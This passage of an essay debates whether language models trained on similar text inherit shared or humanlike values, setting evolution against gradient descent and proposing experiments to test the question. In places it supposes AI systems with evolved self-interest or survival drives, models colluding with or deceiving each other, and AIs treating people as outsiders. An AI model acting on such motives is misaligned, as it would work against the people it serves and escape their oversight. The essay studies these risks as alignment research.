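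Language models learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each parameter would have affected the predictions on a batch of text, adjusts all the parameters, and repeats this for the next batch. The 25-kilobyte guide to faking friendship would take up less than a ten-millionth of the space in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 810 gigabytes of parameters at two bytes each. Soares and Yudkowsky grant that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions, but they think it is much weaker than natural selection's. They would therefore not expect human kindness even from an AI that grew up in a simulated Stone Age tribe.

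*Human Values Are Contingent* describes another shortcut, in which people who imagine themselves in someone else's place start to feel some of what they imagine. This may be why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. A language model has no body or pain signals to start from. The paper compares someone who expects an AI to need empathy to someone who has seen only human arms and so expects a robot arm to contain blood.

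In their view, even the human genome was not enough to make people care about everyone. They think the belief that God made all people equal helped to end slavery, and they aren't sure slavery would have ended without it. They also don't think developers can simply raise an AI like a child, because a different kind of mind would have responded differently to each event in human history.

On another page, *If AIs are trained on human data …*, Soares and Yudkowsky concede that such training makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but say that it "doesn't help much". Human text makes concepts such as kindness more prominent in a model's thinking, and some of the model's drives might end up loosely related to those concepts. Soares and Yudkowsky compare this to lowering the target for monkeys at typewriters from all of Shakespeare to the first act of *Hamlet*. In their view, the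 odds improve enormously but remain hopeless, because an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way.

The bottleneck that Soares and Yudkowsky describe can't be what makes humans special. Every animal's genes have to pass through one, yet few animals have anything like human friendship. Soares and Yudkowsky themselves mention that lions kill other lions' cubs. At most, the bottleneck made real friendship the easiest solution for a species that already lived in groups and depended on allies. They also say that biologists are still exploring guesses about how traits like friendship evolved.

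The argument is also mainly about whether AI will care about people. It leaves open whether similar training would give two models the same internal structure or different ones that produce similar text.

### Evolution or upbringing?

Pope argues that the comparison with evolution misleads because it matches the wrong things. He divides any learning system, whether a person or an AI, into three levels:

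| Level | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Store of what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Parameters |
| Response to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activity of the network |

In this scheme, the training code corresponds to the genome, and the corpus corresponds to a person's experiences, including everything they hear and read. A shared corpus would then be more like a shared upbringing than a shared genome.

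Evolution favoured people who sought out sugar and fat, and people now eat ice cream. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that training a mind for one thing can produce a taste for another. Pope replies that modern people are new learners, not people who were trained in the Stone Age and then moved to the present. They grew up with ice cream and found it rewarding, so it is no surprise that they like it.

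Pope adds that evolution could never have made early humans value spreading their genes as such, because none of them had the concept. Pretraining exposes a language model to concepts such as fairness and kindness, so later training can tie its behaviour to them. He once estimated that about 60% of our evidence on how training shapes values should come from human learning and only 4% from evolution, partly because billions of people have learned values while the species evolved only once. He has since given more weight to experiments on AI.

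The dispute in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also comes up in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. The response concerns sudden jumps in AI ability rather than values, but its objection applies here too. Even if a mechanism that AI lacks explains one development in human history, it doesn't follow that evolution is no evidence at all. That standard would rule out nearly all other historical comparisons.

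Pope also sees no reason why evolution would favour simple solutions more than gradient descent does. He thinks the bottleneck limits what genes can contribute to a learning process, whereas gradient descent adjusts what a network has learned, so the two probably can't be compared. An adult brain has room to store detailed knowledge of when lying pays, yet most adults still care about their friends. Soares and Yudkowsky could reply that guilt and affection, which did come through the bottleneck, steer what people learn. Much would then depend on whether anything in a language model steers its learning in the same way.

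Barnett and colleagues start from the same contrast between evolution and gradient descent as Soares and Yudkowsky but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that evolution controlled human motives only coarsely, so its results were bound to be hard to predict. Gradient descent, they say, controls everything that determines a model's behaviour, so the result should match the training data much more closely. They compare training a model to raising someone in a culture that condemns lending money at interest. That person will almost certainly come to condemn it too.

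But the lending example assumes learners with a human genome. Children absorb their culture's rules partly because they want approval and notice what adults condemn. People have also condemned interest while finding ways to earn it, so controlling what someone says about lending doesn't guarantee control over what they do. The two sides agree that gradient descent has fine control over a model's output, but disagree about whether that control extends to what the model would do in new situations.

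If Pope's scheme is right, it helps the claim that models agree with one another more than the claim that they agree with people:

| Pair | How learning works | What they learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Nearly the same | Differs by family and culture |
| Two companies' language models | Similar | Largely similar text |
| A person and a language model | Very different | Overlaps in language, but the person also has a body and a social life |

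Most current language models use the transformer design and are first trained to predict text, so they share a learning method and much of their training material. A person and a model share only some of that material. Two models could therefore end up with similar values that no human has.

Pope cites experiments to support the view that similar training produces similar networks. In one, researchers joined parts of separately trained networks, and the combination worked. In another, they trained an image classifier with almost 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. They chose what those 40 numbers would control by first recording an ordinary training run, so the result shows only that one run follows a simple path. It doesn't show whether two runs end in the same place, and neither experiment measured values.

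### What text carries over from evolved minds

Human text may carry some of the genome's influence into a model, because everyone who wrote it had a human genome. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI doom*, Jacob Cannell says that training models on the internet partially distills human minds. He claims his theory predicted language models' humanlike quirks, such as difficulty multiplying numbers and susceptibility to flattery. The word "distilling" is loose here, since people don't publish the words they considered and rejected.

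Commenters on Cannell's essay disagreed about how much the quirks prove. One had seen an older OpenAI model make mistakes like an inattentive person's when predicting the output of simple Python commands. Another objected that a system trained to predict people will copy their errors whatever goes on inside it, much as an actress can learn to predict drunk people without being drunk. A third pointed to strings of text that made models behave in ways no human would, and compared the models to realistic painted statues.

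If the genome influences models through text, models should agree most about what all writers have in common. Fear of death and love of children appear in every language, so two models could learn about them from entirely different pages. Opinions on gun control vary between countries, so models should agree less about it unless developers intervene. Models' agreement on the broad ranking of outcomes fits this explanation better than their lean towards self-expression does.

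Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, accepts that pretraining distils human minds and thinks this is the main difficulty. Evolution shaped people to serve their own interests and those of their relatives. They cooperate because each side benefits, so he describes them as allied rather than aligned. An employer and an employee may each act as if they had the other's interests at heart until one of them ends the contract. He finds a grandmother's love for her grandchildren closest to real alignment, because she can no longer have children who would compete with them for her help.

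A base model that learns from human text will therefore also learn deceit, greed and the pursuit of power. Dearnaley thinks this is especially dangerous in a system much more capable than people, because it would gain nothing from an alliance with them. He suggests adding synthetic text, perhaps a trillion tokens, in which humans have ordinary motives and AI systems want only what is good for humans. That would be about a sixth the size of Olmo 3's corpus. The good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* had a large effect with far less text, though they were tested on a small model with a narrow set of questions.

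Dearnaley's account of human motives seems too bleak. A gene for loyalty may have spread because loyalty usually benefited loyal people, but a loyal person needn't be secretly calculating the benefit. Soares and Yudkowsky likewise say that evolution produced some people who are genuinely honest. The corpus records people's conduct and the reasons they give for it, which include real generosity as well as selfishness. Dearnaley's warning still holds in a weaker form, because no developer can assume that a model will inherit only the generosity.

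It is also unclear whether selfishness in a language model would belong to the model or to the characters it plays. Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, contrasts animals, which evolved strong drives for self-preservation, status and power, with language models, which mostly learn to imitate text. Dearnaley agrees that the base model has no survival instinct, but he thinks each character it plays has one, and that post-training has to stop those motives from reaching the assistant. A model could thus acquire evolved self-interest even though it did not evolve, but that self-interest would belong to its characters.

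### Values that refer to their holder

Even if two models inherited exactly the same values from text, they could want incompatible things, because many human values refer to whoever holds them. People care about their own survival, their own children and their own country. Two parents competing for the last place at a good school may agree completely about how much a parent should do for their own child.

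A simple example shows how much conflict can come from identical values. Let each agent $i$ judge an outcome by

$$U_i = a\,W + (1-a)\,S_i,$$

where $W$ is how well things go for everyone, $S_i$ is the agent's own share of some resource, and $a$ is the weight it puts on the common good. Two agents divide a stock of computers, and the first gets a fraction $x$. If an even split is best overall, we can set $W = 4x(1-x)$. The values of $x$ that the two agents consider ideal are then

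$$x_1 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1-a}{8a}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1-a}{8a},$$

until $a$ falls to 0.2, where each agent wants everything.

| Weight on the common good | First agent's share, if it decides | First agent's share, if the second decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 38% |
| 0.2 or less | 100% | 0% |

The agents have identical values in every row, but in the last row they are in total conflict. Some of the outcomes Mazeika and colleagues asked about refer to the model itself, such as receiving a pet parrot. Researchers could test how much of the agreement between models depends on the word "you" by replacing it with a particular model's name.

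It isn't clear what "me" refers to for a model. Dearnaley asks whether an AI would die when it changes persona, when a conversation ends or when its company retires it. Thousands of copies share one interest in survival if "me" means the parameters, but each has its own if "me" means the current conversation. "My group" is just as unclear. Models from two rival companies might each take it to mean their own company's systems, which would set them against each other, or all AI systems, which would unite them and might set them against people.

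Humanlike values might not be enough to make AI safe. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that an ordinary human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, probably for selfish reasons, so an AI could cause a disaster without alien preferences. Humans have fought wars throughout history despite their shared genome, and peace between them depends partly on laws, trade and the fact that no individual can overpower everyone else.

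Soares and Yudkowsky face this difficulty too, because the friendship they hope for is relative to whoever has it. People care more about their own friends than about strangers, so an AI with exactly the human capacity for friendship could befriend other AIs and treat people as outsiders. Even if gradient descent had found the same shortcut as evolution, the result might not have been what they wanted.

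### What would a common prior secure?

A common value prior would most reliably help models understand each other. Soares and Yudkowsky say that an AI can't use itself as a template for predicting humans, but it could do so for another model that learned from similar text. It would only have to work out what it would do in the other's place. In people, this way of predicting others seems to have led to empathy by accident. It might do the same in models, or only make them better at bargaining with or deceiving each other.

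A common prior should also lead two models to similar judgments on questions in which neither has a stake, such as whether a stranger in a story behaved cruelly. For the models' goals to be compatible, it must also be true either that their values don't refer to the model holding them or that their interests don't conflict.

Similar judgments would bring shared mistakes with them. Suppose that three models from different companies each give the wrong answer to 10% of moral questions, and a developer goes by the majority. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong on

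$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028,$$

or 2.8% of the questions. If all three learned the same errors from the same text, the majority is wrong on 10%, and asking three models is no better than asking one. Nobody who looks only at their answers could easily tell the difference, because the models would agree just as confidently when they were wrong.

People also share flaws, such as visual illusions and a weakness for sugar, but their values vary a good deal. Soares and Yudkowsky call such variation a bad sign for engineers, who want repeatable results. But variation also helps people catch errors, because someone with a different upbringing may notice what everyone else has missed. If a common corpus made AI systems more uniform than people are, it would remove some of that protection.

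### How experiments could narrow the disagreement

Researchers could test the argument from the bottleneck by training several copies of a model to behave kindly in the same situations, with a different limit on how many parameters training can change in each copy, and then testing the copies in unfamiliar situations. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right about why evolution produced real friendliness, a tight limit should favour a general disposition over a list of special cases, so the most restricted copies should generalise best. If Pope is right that gradient descent already strongly favours simple solutions, the limit should matter much less. A bad result for the restricted copies would be harder to interpret, because they might have learned too little.

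A second experiment would separate the effect of the corpus from the effects of architecture and training method. Pope expects the corpus to matter more than the details of the other two. Researchers could train two different designs on the same text, and one design on two different bodies of text, then compare all the base models' choices. If the models grouped by text, the shared corpus would explain much of the similarity that the claim requires. Grouping by design would suggest that today's models are alike more because nearly all of them are transformers.

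The two sides should also make different predictions about unfamiliar situations. If models share only the ability to produce similar text, they should agree less as tasks move further from the corpus. If they share values in a deeper sense, their agreement should hold up fairly well, except where long reinforcement learning on different tasks has changed them. Researchers could measure agreement between different companies' models, and also between copies of one model that differ only in their random seeds, where any disagreement couldn't come from differences in training text.

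Experiments on present models can't settle what would happen to values in a system far more capable than people. Pope expects values to remain recognisable as ability grows, and gives the example of a dog lover who gains great power and still doesn't want a world without dogs. Soares and Yudkowsky expect a superintelligent AI's drives to be at most vaguely related to human concepts. Barnett and colleagues complain that this prediction can't be tested until it is too late. However, the prediction would be more credible if agreement on unfamiliar tasks fell from one generation of models to the next, and less so if it rose.
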